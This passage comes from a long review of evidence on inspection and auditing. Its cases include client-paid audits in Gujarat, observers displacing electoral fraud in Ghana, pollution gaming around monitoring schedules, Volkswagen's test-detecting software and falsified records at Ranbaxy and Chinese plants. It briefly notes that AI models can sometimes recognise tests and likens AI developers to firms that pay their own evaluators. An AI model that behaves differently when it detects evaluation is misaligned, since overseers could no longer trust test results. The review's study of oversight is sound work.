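Wirecard also paid for one of the reports that led to its collapse. After the Financial Times questioned its accounts, the company hired KPMG, another large accounting firm, for a special audit. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify a large part of Wirecard's business. KPMG was under intense public scrutiny, and the harm to its reputation from wrongly clearing Wirecard would probably have outweighed anything it could earn from the company.

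### The case for letting the client pay

KPMG's report supports the main argument for client-paid audit, which is that auditors depend on their reputations. There is some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could sometimes charge more. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation should matter more where a few large firms dominate, but point out that American financial audit was already highly concentrated when its major scandals happened. Reputation also restrains an auditor only if somebody eventually discovers the truth, and Dyck and colleagues estimated that most corporate frauds never came to light.

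A better argument against assigning auditors by lottery is that a financial auditor can take months to understand a bank's books, and sending a new firm every year would waste much of that knowledge. A regulator could assign auditors for several years at a time, as Duflo and colleagues suggest, and draw only from qualified firms. The Gujarat lottery used certified auditors, and more of them volunteered than it needed. If only two or three firms in the world can do a particular audit, a lottery among them offers much less protection, especially if they also hope to sell the company other services.

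Client-paid audit also costs the government little and can be quick. Managers of factory-auditing companies told Short and colleagues that sending back the same auditors saves time because they know the site and its staff. But returning auditors record fewer violations, so some of the time saved may come from looking less closely. Governments can also avoid charging taxpayers for audits without letting plants choose their auditors. Under Gujarat's permanent scheme, plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor.

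Finally, a company may be more open with an auditor it has chosen. Engineers will explain a complicated system to someone they trust, but may give a stranger only what the rules require. This matters most where the auditor has no legal right to see anything. A regulator can make access compulsory, but helpful answers are harder to compel. None of the studies here measured how much less a company cooperates when it can no longer choose its auditor.

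### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Only the complete Gujarat package has experimental support, and only for pollution that a second team could measure again within days. The case for paying auditors for accuracy rests on a change over time within that experiment. The evidence for making someone other than the audited party pay, and for inspecting the auditors, comes from non-experimental comparisons. There is an argument for assigning auditors at random, but nobody has tested that measure on its own.

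Compulsory rotation is popular with reformers, and three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported it when Congress was drafting the 2002 law, but Congress did not adopt it. Sending different individuals seems to help slightly in factory audits. Gujarat's limit of three years per audit firm did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the next firm also needed to please the plant. Arthur Andersen's former clients also got new auditors, but the panic after Enron may explain much of what those auditors found.

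The Gujarat reform applies only by analogy to company accounts, or to AI developers that pay their own evaluators. The analogy is strongest where there are many qualified auditors and a back-checker can repeat the auditor's measurements without relying on the audited party. If the back-checker has to read the same documents as the auditor, a forgery may deceive both.

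## Do inspected parties move or time their misconduct to avoid inspection?

Displacement means that misconduct moves to a place, time or form that inspectors don't examine. For example, a plant may burn its dirtiest fuel on days when nobody is measuring. A back-check can show that an auditor misread a chimney's emissions, but it can't catch that kind of evasion, however honest the auditors are. Researchers who look only at inspected sites will count displaced misconduct as prevented. Comparing them with uninspected sites can overstate deterrence even more, because displacement reduces misconduct at inspected sites and increases it at uninspected ones.

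### Registering voters at the next centre

Political parties in Ghana have a reason to pad the electoral register, because stuffing ballot boxes will attract attention if the votes outnumber the registered voters. In 2008 the Electoral Commission expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million, which took the provisional register above the country's estimated adult population. Some people had registered again by mistake after losing their voter cards, but the two main parties also accused each other of transporting supporters to register illegally.

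*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities*, by Ichino and Schündeln, reports an experiment in which a coalition of Ghanaian civil society groups sent observers to watch voter registration. The researchers put constituencies with similar results at the previous election into groups of three and randomly chose one from each group to receive observers. Within those 13 constituencies, observers visited about a quarter of the electoral areas, also chosen at random. The other 26 constituencies got no observers. The observers came without warning, stayed for an hour or two at first, and returned later for up to a full day, but party agents had vans and could warn one another.

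On average, an area's voter register grew by 26% between 2004 and 2008. Growth was 3.5 percentage points lower in areas with an observer than in unobserved areas of the same constituency. But growth was about 2.7 points higher for each observed area within five kilometres, so party agents apparently took some people to another registration centre nearby. After allowing for this displacement, Ichino and Schündeln also found that growth was 4.1 points lower throughout constituencies with observers than in those without, perhaps because news of the observers spread, though this estimate is less certain (p = 0.086).

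Observers might instead have made officials stricter about whom they registered. When Ichino and Schündeln surveyed officials afterwards, about 60% of those who said observers had come also said that registrants had to show identification, compared with 56% of those who reported no observers. This is weak evidence because many of the officials had not worked on the registration. But stricter officials would not explain why registration grew faster in neighbouring areas. Nobody checked whether individual registrations were fraudulent, so the study measures suspicious growth rather than proven fraud.

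Research on Ghana's 2012 election suggests that the type of misconduct parties move to avoid observers depends on how competitive the area is. *Electoral fraud or violence* found that observers reduced both fraud and violence at the polling stations they monitored. Where one party dominated, its activists used their local networks to move fraud to unobserved stations. In competitive areas, parties instead moved violence, which takes less local organisation. *Election Observers and Electoral Fraud*, which also covers polling day in Ghana, found that unobserved stations near observed ones were 75% more likely to have fraud than stations with no observers nearby.

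Election observers seemed to reduce fraud in Armenia's 2003 presidential election, which Hyde (2007) studied in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*. Supporters of the incumbent, Robert Kocharian, committed widespread fraud. The staff who gave international observers their lists of polling stations didn't know how each station was likely to vote, so the assignment was close to random. In the first round, Kocharian's share was 5.8 points lower at the stations that observers visited. Officially he won 49.5% of the vote, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a run-off. His second-round share was also lower at stations that observers had visited only in the first round, which suggests that the effect outlasted the visit. *The Effect of Election Observation* also reports immediate and lasting effects in Ukraine's 2004 election.

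Fraud may not explain the whole gap in Armenia. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* points out that the observers' presence could have affected the vote indirectly. In Indonesia's 2004 presidential election, where few people suspected widespread fraud, randomly assigned observers raised the incumbent's share of the vote. Hyde thinks polling officials followed the rules more closely when observers were there.

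Hyde's comparison also can't separate fraud that observers prevented from fraud that they displaced, because both would make Kocharian's vote share lower at observed stations than at unobserved ones. The observers moved between stations without announcing their routes, so his supporters had only hours to react, while party agents in Ghana had a 13-day registration period. Large-scale displacement was therefore less likely in Armenia, but Ghana's 2012 election shows that parties can displace fraud on that scale on polling day.

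### Cleaner air one day in six

US counties must keep airborne particles below a national limit set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A county that fails faces stricter controls on its factories and may lose federal money for roads. Many monitoring sites collect the particles on filters, which staff must replace and send to a laboratory. Such a site costs about $41,000 a year to run every day and about $21,000 to run one day in six. The EPA lets many sites run one day in six and has published the dates before each year begins.

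Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites where monitors ran one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It is hard to think of anything except the monitoring schedule that would follow a six-day cycle.

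Zou's further checks support the same conclusion. He found no gap around sites that measured the air every day, or at more than 800 sites that mostly used the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At sites that measured every sixth day, the gap disappeared after a site closed. The gap was largest when a county was in danger of failing, which is when the incentive to cheat was strongest. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, but there was no gap when pollution had been far below it.

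It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA passes or fails whole counties, so a single factory gains little by cutting its own emissions on monitored days. Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. Many issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. They were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, although Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. The difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was also larger in areas with many wood-product manufacturers, which pollute heavily and often run below full capacity, so they may find it easier to slow down for a day.

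The polluters don't seem to have shifted their emissions from monitored days to unmonitored ones. Zou compared monitoring sites that closed with others in the same state that stayed open. After a closure, pollution rose on the days when the site would have been running and hardly changed on other days, so monitoring had made the air cleaner only on the days when the monitor ran.

More frequent checks may help. At sites that ran one day in three, Zou found a pollution gap of less than 0.3% between monitored and unmonitored days, which was not statistically significant. However, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when such sites were offline, and 4% higher when sites meant to run every day were offline.

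The two studies may disagree because they compare different days. Zou used the published calendar, while the inspector general compared days when a site was online with days when it was offline. A daily site should be offline only when it has broken down or somebody has switched it off. Equipment might break down more often in bad air, but the state and local agencies that run the sites also have a motive to switch them off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a test for whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect pollution to rise.

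The EPA Office of Inspector General did not find malicious behaviour at any particular site, but it recommended that the agency restrict access to the schedule and regularly check the sites against other measurements of pollution. The EPA agreed to both recommendations.

### Correcting only the figure that someone can check

A company that can't avoid inspectors may change how it cheats. Companies pay tax on profit, so a company can evade tax by understating its sales or overstating its costs. Tax authorities often check reported sales against information from third parties, such as customers, but they usually find costs harder to check.

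Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority told firms that it had found discrepancies in the revenue on their past returns. Most firms did not respond. Those that did reported more revenue, and when the authority told them the third-party estimate, they matched it. But they also reported an extra 96 cents of costs for every extra dollar of revenue.

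Suppose a firm has reported sales of $100,000 and costs of $90,000, but the tax authority has evidence of $120,000 in sales. If the firm corrects only its sales, its taxable profit rises from $10,000 to $30,000. If it also adds 96 cents of costs for each extra dollar of sales, its taxable profit rises to only $10,800. An official who checked only the sales figure would think the firm had fully corrected its report.

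Some of the extra costs could be genuine, because a shop that hides sales may also have hidden its purchases of the goods it sold. But costs that nearly cancel the new revenue are suspicious when the authority can verify only the revenue. Carrillo and colleagues do not think governments should give up on third-party information, which they expect to become more useful as it covers more kinds of transaction and authorities get better at checking the remaining figures.

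In Olken's road-building experiment in Java, officials who expected an audit stole less money but gave more of the paid jobs to their relatives. The relatives did at least some work for their pay, so this favouritism did less damage to the road than the theft it partly replaced.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. US regulators ran these tests in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a set pattern of speeds. The software detected the test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's 2015 notice of violation. Zou cites the case as an example of what polluters can do when they can anticipate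 how a regulator will monitor them.

Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised laboratory tests and lowered emissions during them, so repeating those tests would not have exposed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on American roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. The two Volkswagens emitted far more than the limit, although both had passed in the laboratory, while the third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed within it. California's air regulator investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to using the software.

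The researchers did not need to find the software or get help from anyone inside the company. They needed a car and a way of measuring it that the car did not recognise. Volkswagen could not stop them, because anyone can obtain a car. An inspector who needs the company's permission to examine its product is in a weaker position, since the company may learn when and how the test will take place. (AI models can sometimes recognise tests too, as a later section discusses.)

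### Do unannounced visits solve the problem?

A hospital that knows the date of an inspection can update its paperwork and put its best staff on duty. If organisations prepare like this, the obvious remedy is to visit unannounced. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, note that politicians and regulators have high expectations of such visits.

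In *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) report a randomised trial of whether advance warning changes what hospital inspectors find. They invited all 30 of Denmark's public hospitals, and 23 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. They expected inspectors to find more failures to meet the national standards when they came without warning, but found no difference between the two groups in how well the hospitals met the standards.

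With only 23 hospitals, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. Participation was also voluntary, and the hospitals with the most to hide may have been among the seven that did not take part. Many hospital standards cover matters such as written procedures and staff training, which a hospital can't fix in a week or two, so advance notice may have little effect on whether hospitals meet them.

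A much larger American study seems to contradict the Danish result. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects each one for about a week every 18 to 36 months without announcing the date. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1.7 million admissions at 1,984 hospitals, all of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans.

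Patients admitted while inspectors were present were slightly less likely to die. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, a difference of about one death in 550 patients. The effect was largest at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjusting for other differences, Barnett and colleagues estimated that fall at 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be very small.

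The hospitals do not seem to have achieved this by turning patients away, because the number of admissions did not change significantly. Nobody knows what the staff did differently. According to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers think closer attention may have improved clinical decisions, and Barnett compares the effect to traffic slowing when drivers see a police officer.

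The Danish trial tested whether inspectors see more failures when a hospital has had no warning. The American study tested whether patients do better while inspectors are in the building, and none of its hospitals had been told the date. An unannounced visit leaves no time to prepare, but staff know the inspectors are there once they arrive. If doctors and nurses immediately become more careful, inspectors will see this more careful work whether or not the visit was announced. That would produce both results, but it is only a possible explanation because the Danish standards and American death rates measure such different things.

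The American results also suggest that the possibility of a visit didn't keep staff equally careful all year. It may still have had some effect, but comparing weeks could not reveal it because the threat of a visit was much the same in all of them.

Unannounced visits should work best against misconduct that takes longer to hide than the inspectors take to reach it. Someone can unlock a fire exit while the inspectors are signing in, but a contractor can't put missing gravel under a finished road. Unannounced visits don't stop people from moving their misconduct elsewhere. The observers in Ghana arrived without warning, but party agents went to other places once they knew where the observers were.

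### Calculating the net effect

To find out what inspection achieved overall, subtract the increase at uninspected sites from the reduction at inspected ones:

net reduction = (fall per inspected site × number inspected) − (rise per uninspected site × number uninspected)

In a hypothetical group of 100 factories, each commits ten violations a year. Inspectors start visiting 25 of them. Violations at those 25 fall to six per factory, but some of the work moves to the other 75, where violations rise to 10.8 per factory.

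| | Factories | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 25 | 250 | 150 |
| Not inspected | 75 | 750 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 960 |

Total violations have fallen by only 4%, even though the inspected factories have 44% fewer than the others. Of the 100 violations that disappeared from the inspected factories, 60 moved elsewhere, so comparing the two groups makes inspections look more effective than they were. To detect this, a researcher needs to know how the uninspected factories would have behaved without any inspections nearby. Ghana's 26 constituencies without observers were useful because they provided this kind of comparison.

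Armenia had no such comparison group. Observers visited 42% of polling stations in the first round, and Hyde multiplies this by the 5.8-point gap to estimate that they lowered Kocharian's national share by 2.4 points. The calculation assumes that no fraud moved to unobserved stations. If displacement raised his share there, part of the 5.8-point gap came from that rise. Assuming that stations were of equal size, the net reduction would be 2.4 points minus the rise, so a rise of 2.4 points would cancel it.

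Ichino and Schündeln estimate that observers in Ghana prevented 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, after allowing for displacement. Their figures imply that these constituencies had about 580,000 registered voters in 2004, so observers reduced the register's growth by only about 0.8 percentage points. With the same effect across the country, the programme would have prevented about 87,000 registrations, which is more than the winner's margin of less than 50,000 votes in the 2008 presidential run-off. But the constituencies were not a representative sample, and the effect might change if observers were everywhere.

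The evidence that registrations moved is also stronger than the evidence of a net reduction. When Ichino and Schündeln left out the effect of nearby observers, they found no significant difference in registration growth between areas with and without an observer, or between constituencies with and without them. EGAP, a network of researchers who study governance, is more confident that observers reduced fraud overall in the 2012 election. Its *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana* reports that overvoting rose by only 13% at unobserved stations, even in districts with many observers. Observers also deterred fraud at unobserved stations in competitive districts, but displacement was very large in party strongholds.

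When inspection stops some misconduct and moves the rest elsewhere, there is still a gain if the misconduct that moves does less harm than the misconduct that stops. Counting violations is enough to measure the gain only when all violations are equally harmful. For example, if police abandon two of every three interrogations at a station and move the third to a secret flat, there are fewer interrogations, but the suspect in the flat may suffer worse torture.

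Moving misconduct also takes effort, and inspectors can make it harder. In Ghana, displacement was strongest over short distances, presumably because agents needed more time and fuel to take people further. Ichino and Schündeln advise observer groups to concentrate their people where they expect the most displacement. If observers cover a cluster of neighbouring centres, an agent has to drive further to find an unobserved one, but other parts of the country get fewer observers.

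Zou estimates that pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, which were one day in six, making the air about 0.3% cleaner on average. But only monitored days count towards the legal limit, so a county can pass when its air on other days would make it fail. The EPA Office of Inspector General calculated that 18% of the monitoring sites with worse air when they were offline would go from meeting the limit to breaking it if the offline pollution counted. Breaking the limit brings controls that apply every day of the year. If a small cut on monitored days lets a county avoid those controls, its residents may breathe dirtier air than they would have under an accurate test.

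## What happens when the inspected party keeps the records?

An organisation that writes its own records may not need to move its misconduct elsewhere to hide it. Inspectors are seldom present when misconduct happens, so they depend heavily on records made at the time. A factory can make people work through the night in a building an auditor will visit next month, because by then the main trace of the night shift is an attendance book that the factory fills in. In the worked example on the theory of deterrence, no number of visits could deter a firm that destroyed most of its records.

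### Four powers over a record

Controlling records means deciding what to record, keep, change and show. One organisation often holds all four powers, but an outsider may be able to take away some of them.

An inspected party that decides what to record can avoid recording evidence of its own misconduct. In September 2013 officials closed access lanes to a bridge between New Jersey and New York, causing days of traffic jams and the Bridgegate scandal. Some people suspected that somebody had deliberately shut down an air monitor in nearby Jersey City during the jams. Mu and colleagues found that this monitor's sampling rate was 33% lower on days when the local government had warned the public about bad air. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States and found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The pattern doesn't prove that anyone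 switched a monitor off, because hot weather can produce smog and might also strain the equipment. But random breakdowns would not be most frequent when officials were forecasting dirty air.

An inspected party that keeps its own records can destroy the damaging ones. In 2002 CIA officers videotaped interrogations of two prisoners at a secret site, including waterboarding, a form of torture by near-drowning. The agency destroyed 92 tapes in November 2005, and the public learned of this two years later. Senate investigators reconstructed much of what happened in the interrogations from internal cables the agency had kept. A large organisation tends to record the same event in several places, and the people who destroy one record may overlook the others or need them for their work.

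For an organisation hiding misconduct, altering a record can be safer than destroying it, because it leaves no gap to explain. In 1989 a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 people. South Yorkshire Police then collected statements from the officers who had been there. An independent panel reported in 2012 that the police had substantially amended 164 of the statements, and in 116 of them had removed or softened criticism of the policing. The panel could establish this because the original statements had survived.

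A party may also keep an accurate record and show inspectors a different one. Some factories that supply Western brands keep two sets of books, one with the real hours and wages and one for auditors. In 2006 BusinessWeek quoted an anonymous compliance manager at a multinational company who said that the share of its Chinese suppliers caught submitting false payroll records had risen from 46% to 75% in four years. The increase could mean that auditors had become better at spotting false books. But factory managers need to know what they owe their workers, so there is often an accurate set that a bookkeeper has seen.

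### Income that somebody else reports

The best evidence that independent records deter cheating comes from a study of Danish income tax. Danish employers and banks tell the tax authority much of what they pay people, while self-employed people largely report their own earnings. Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

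The audits found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers reported themselves. The audits and the threatening letters also led people to declare more self-reported income the following year, but had no effect on income reported by third parties. An employee who leaves her salary off her tax return contradicts a figure the authority already has, so she can expect the authority to notice without an audit. In Becker's terms, the employer's report already makes detection almost certain, so the threat of an audit does not deter her further.

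People were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of income. Those who choose self-employment may be more willing to take risks, and their costs and earnings are harder to define than a salary. That might explain some of the difference, but probably not why the letters affected only one kind of income. The audits would also have had trouble finding cash wages that neither the employer nor the worker reported. An employer's record deters evasion only if it exists, and an employer who also saves money by not reporting wages may not keep one.

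### Automatic monitors in China

The Chinese government judged local officials partly by how clean their air was, but let those officials collect the pollution readings. Before 2012 local environmental bureaus sent the figures to the central authority, which did not validate them. Officials could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings from its own monitor. These were typically higher than the official ones, which gave residents some reason to be suspicious.

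From 2012 the government connected the monitoring stations to a national network that sent each reading to the central government and the public in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares reported pollution just before and just after the exact date of the change in 123 cities with 654 stations, since a new data connection should not have suddenly changed the real air.

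Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation, and the increase lasted. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and the stations went on measuring PM10 with the same equipment and method. Greenstone and colleagues examined 74 cities individually and found signs of underreporting in 33. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air underreported most.

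The new system also required readings from at least 20 hours of each day instead of 12, so some of the jump may have come from filling in missing hours that nobody had hidden on purpose, although the old rule had also let officials drop the worst ones. Either way, taking the readings out of local hands made the figures more accurate but did not immediately make the air cleaner. Residents began searching online for face masks and air filters as soon as their cities joined the network. This suggests they had been protecting themselves too little, although the government was also telling people more about pollution at the time.

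### Automatic does not mean independent

Chinese power plants also have automatic monitors, but the plants operate these themselves. In July 2014 the government tightened the limit on sulphur dioxide, and set a much lower limit for plants in the most polluted and populous regions than for plants elsewhere. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the plants' own readings with those of a NASA satellite. A satellite can't tell neighbouring chimneys apart, so the comparison used 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres.

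| | Regions with the milder limit | Regions with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the limit, in milligrams per cubic metre | From 400 to 200 | From 400 to 50 |
| Fall in sulphur dioxide reported by the plants | 28% | 40% |
| Fall measured by satellite | 19% | None |

The table converts the paper's logarithmic units to percentages, so the 40% appears in the paper as 51%. In the regions with the milder limit, the two sources matched almost exactly when Karplus and colleagues looked only at the most isolated plants. This makes satellite error a less likely explanation for the disagreement in the strictest regions. Other factories nearby did not report an increase in emissions, so they probably did not cancel out a real reduction by the power plants.

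Falsification is not the only possible explanation. Plants may have switched production to dirtier, unmonitored boilers at the same site. The strict regions also supplied only 190 monthly observations, probably from fewer than ten plants, and the uncertainty range around the 40% figure is about 4% to 62%. By their own readings, plants there initially met the new limit only about half the time. More would presumably have reported success if every manager had been free to invent figures. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal but may have increased where compliance was expensive.

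The Chinese government later handed control of the city stations to private firms that it selected. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that local governments then started doing business with the firms monitoring them. According to slides presenting the paper, a firm's chance of winning a contract from a government it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts, reported levels of fine particles fell by 6%, while satellite measurements showed no change.

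A firm that has just opened an office in a city might win contracts there for innocent reasons, but that would not explain why only the reported pollution fell. Unlike the Gujarat plants that hired their own auditors, the local government could not choose its monitor, but it could still offer the firm other work. The fall of 6% is small beside the 35% jump after automation, though, so local governments seem to have regained only some of their influence over the data. (The two figures are for different sizes of particle, so the comparison is rough.)

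### False test dates and missing recordings

Records may be unreliable when the inspected party creates them, as they were at Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker that sold generic medicines in the United States. Drug makers have to store samples and test them at set intervals to show that a medicine remains effective until its expiry date. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. The company admitted that it had carried out some tests weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. Tests that should have been months apart had sometimes taken place on the same day or within a few days of each other.

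An official who read the reports would have seen tests at the right intervals. Retesting the tablets would not have revealed the false dates either, because a chemist can measure a tablet's current strength but not when it was last tested. The FDA had the right to inspect the company's factories, but it learned of the falsified data from a former executive, Dinesh Thakur.

Recording interrogations has a better reputation. *Video recording in police custody*, a factsheet for detention monitors, quotes the CPT's report on its 2006 visit to Ireland, which said that recording in police interview rooms "may have been a significant contributing factor" in reducing the ill-treatment that detainees alleged. This wording is cautious and concerns allegations rather than proven abuse. Officers who know where the cameras are can also hit a suspect out of their view, such as in a car.

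In their study of torture prevention, Carver and Handley observed that custody recordings tend to fail when a detainee alleges abuse. The police usually run the cameras and store the files, so the people under suspicion control the best evidence. But nobody looks for most recordings unless there is a complaint, so even an honest force with unreliable cameras would discover its missing recordings mainly after complaints.

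An outsider can test whether recordings are missing by accident or by design by comparing interrogations that led to complaints with a random sample of all interrogations. If 5% of the random sample have no recording and the cameras fail by accident, about 5% of the interrogations that led to complaints should have none either. If the figure is 40%, somebody is probably interfering with the recordings, or officers are switching the cameras off before they hit people. Mu and colleagues use the same reasoning when they compare an air monitor's shutdowns on alert days with those on other days. The outsider needs a list of all interrogations, drawn from a record that the police did not compile for the purpose, such as the register of people entering the station.

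### Keeping a copy out of reach

The obvious remedy is to send a copy of each record to somebody outside the organisation before anyone has a reason to change it. Danish employers in effect do this when they report salaries, and Chinese monitoring stations do it when they send readings to the central government. An organisation can still alter its own copy, but anyone who compares it with the outsider's copy will see the change. An organisation can also keep the only full copy in a form that makes later changes detectable, as some computer systems do with tamper-evident logs.

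Copying a record does not make it more accurate. If Ranbaxy had sent its false test dates to an independent archive on the day it invented them, the archive would have preserved false dates. The power plants' readings also went to a public website every hour, but control of the instrument mattered more there than the location of the copy.

An outsider's copy of the records may also cover too little. In Ecuador, the tax authority could check firms' sales but not their costs. The outsider can also be persuaded to ignore misconduct, as the local governments' dealings with their monitoring firms suggest. Splitting the record between several outsiders would make that harder, as long as they do not all depend on the inspected party for business.

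### Making a missing record expensive

Governments can also order an organisation to keep its records. After Enron, a US law required accounting firms to keep their audit papers for at least five years and made destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Such a duty helps inspectors even when an organisation breaks it, because they can punish the breach without proving what the missing records contained. In September 2022 two US regulators fined a group of Wall Street firms a total of about $1.8 billion for failing to preserve private messages in which staff had discussed business. The regulators did not need to show that any of the messages concealed a fraud.

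These fines are evidence that regulators can punish missing records, but not that the punishment deters misconduct. Bankers who can't use private messages can talk in person, which leaves no record. A duty to retain records applies only once a record exists, and it gives people who expect an investigation a reason to write less down. It can therefore improve the records of honest business and still make misconduct harder to trace.

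Courts can go further and draw an adverse inference, assuming that a missing record would have hurt the party that lost it. The rule is strongest if it applies however the record was lost, because otherwise a guilty party can claim to have been careless. But it then also punishes honest organisations with poor filing. Since 2015, a US federal rule has given careless parties more protection by letting courts presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to keep it from the other side.

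The European Court of Human Rights is stricter with the police. If someone enters custody healthy and comes out injured, the state has to give a convincing explanation. A missing recording then weakens the state's case, because the police may have no other way to prove that the detainee fell. This rule should give governments a reason to keep the cameras working, but it is less effective against the methods that Rejali describes, which leave no injury to explain.

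Another option is for courts to refuse to hear evidence from unrecorded interrogations, as a UN investigator on torture recommended in 2002. Officers who want a confession for use in court would then have to record the interrogation. The rule would not restrain officers who want information or simply want to punish the suspect, and those who want a confession could still beat him first and record him confessing calmly afterwards.

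Penalties for falsifying records have often been too low, or the law has covered too few kinds of record. Karplus and colleagues report that Chinese plants historically faced lower penalties for falsifying data than for exceeding the pollution limit, so a manager whose plant was over the limit could reduce the expected fine by lying. A higher penalty might have removed that incentive. In Britain, the problem was the scope of the offence. Two retired police officers and a former police solicitor went on trial over the altered Hillsborough statements, but the case collapsed in 2021 when the judge ruled that changing the statements was not perverting the course of justice, because they had been prepared for a public inquiry.

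### Checking the paperwork against people and things

An inspector who distrusts a record can ask the people it describes. In *Suppliers' Compliance with MNCs' Codes of Conduct*, Egels-Zandén (2007) interviewed workers from nine Chinese toy factories without their managers' knowledge. All nine factories broke some of their customers' standards, and more than two-thirds broke most of them, despite visits from the customers' auditors. The workers told the researcher things that the auditors had missed, though nine factories are too few to represent an industry.

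Interviews can reveal events that nobody recorded, which better record-keeping cannot do, but only if witnesses saw the events and are not too frightened to describe them. Workers may also protect a factory because they want its overtime pay. Factory workers often know how long they worked last week, but a patient who took a weak antibiotic does not know what happened in the laboratory, and the victims of the worst abuse may be dead.

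Physical measurements do not depend on anyone's memory or courage. Holes dug in Javanese roads for Olken's study showed that some of the gravel listed on receipts was missing, and nuclear inspectors used samples to contradict North Korea's declaration about its plutonium. Measurement is much less useful for detecting threats, cash bribes or beatings that leave no marks.

Even pollution can be hard to measure from outside. Only 16% of the power plants in Karplus and colleagues' data were isolated enough for a satellite comparison. A regulator could use satellites to choose which of those plants to inspect, but it would need instruments on the ground to check the rest. Sulphur dioxide also does not stay in the air for long, so an inspector who arrives a month after a discharge can measure only what the plant is emitting on the day of the visit.

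### Insiders who report

An employee may know which records are false and what misconduct left no record. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) identifies who first revealed the frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of exposed frauds |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 16% |
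| Auditors | 14% |
| Journalists | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6% |

These figures come from the 2007 working paper. Other people exposed the remaining 31% of frauds. Employees exposed more frauds than auditors did, and about three times as many as the SEC, the regulator responsible for protecting investors. Before the 2002 law that followed Enron, people whose job included finding fraud uncovered only 35% of these cases. Afterwards their share rose to just over half, so official scrutiny seems to have improved, although the scandals could also have made auditors and regulators more alert.

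The shares describe only frauds that somebody exposed. Employees may have known about many of the others and kept quiet, with good reason. Of the employee whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues could identify, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result.

Money can help offset this. An employee who successfully sues a company for defrauding the US government can receive part of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards led employees to expose more fraud without producing more frivolous lawsuits. In a later version, they reported that the prospect of a better reputation was usually a weak motive, except for journalists working on large cases. Thakur received more than $48 million for his part in the Ranbaxy case. But he had left the company in 2005 and had to wait eight years for the settlement, which few people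 could afford to do for a reward they might not get.

Whistleblowers are least likely to help when very few people know about the misconduct, or when everyone who knows has taken part. Two officers who beat a suspect in a car can be fairly sure that neither will report it, since the first to speak would be admitting to a crime. A secret is harder to keep when more people know it, but outsiders may still not believe the person who reveals it. An insider helps an inspector most by supplying details that the inspector can check elsewhere, such as the night of the beating, the car the officers used and the time they brought the suspect to the station.

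## Can inspectors deter or expose a state that hides a weapons programme?

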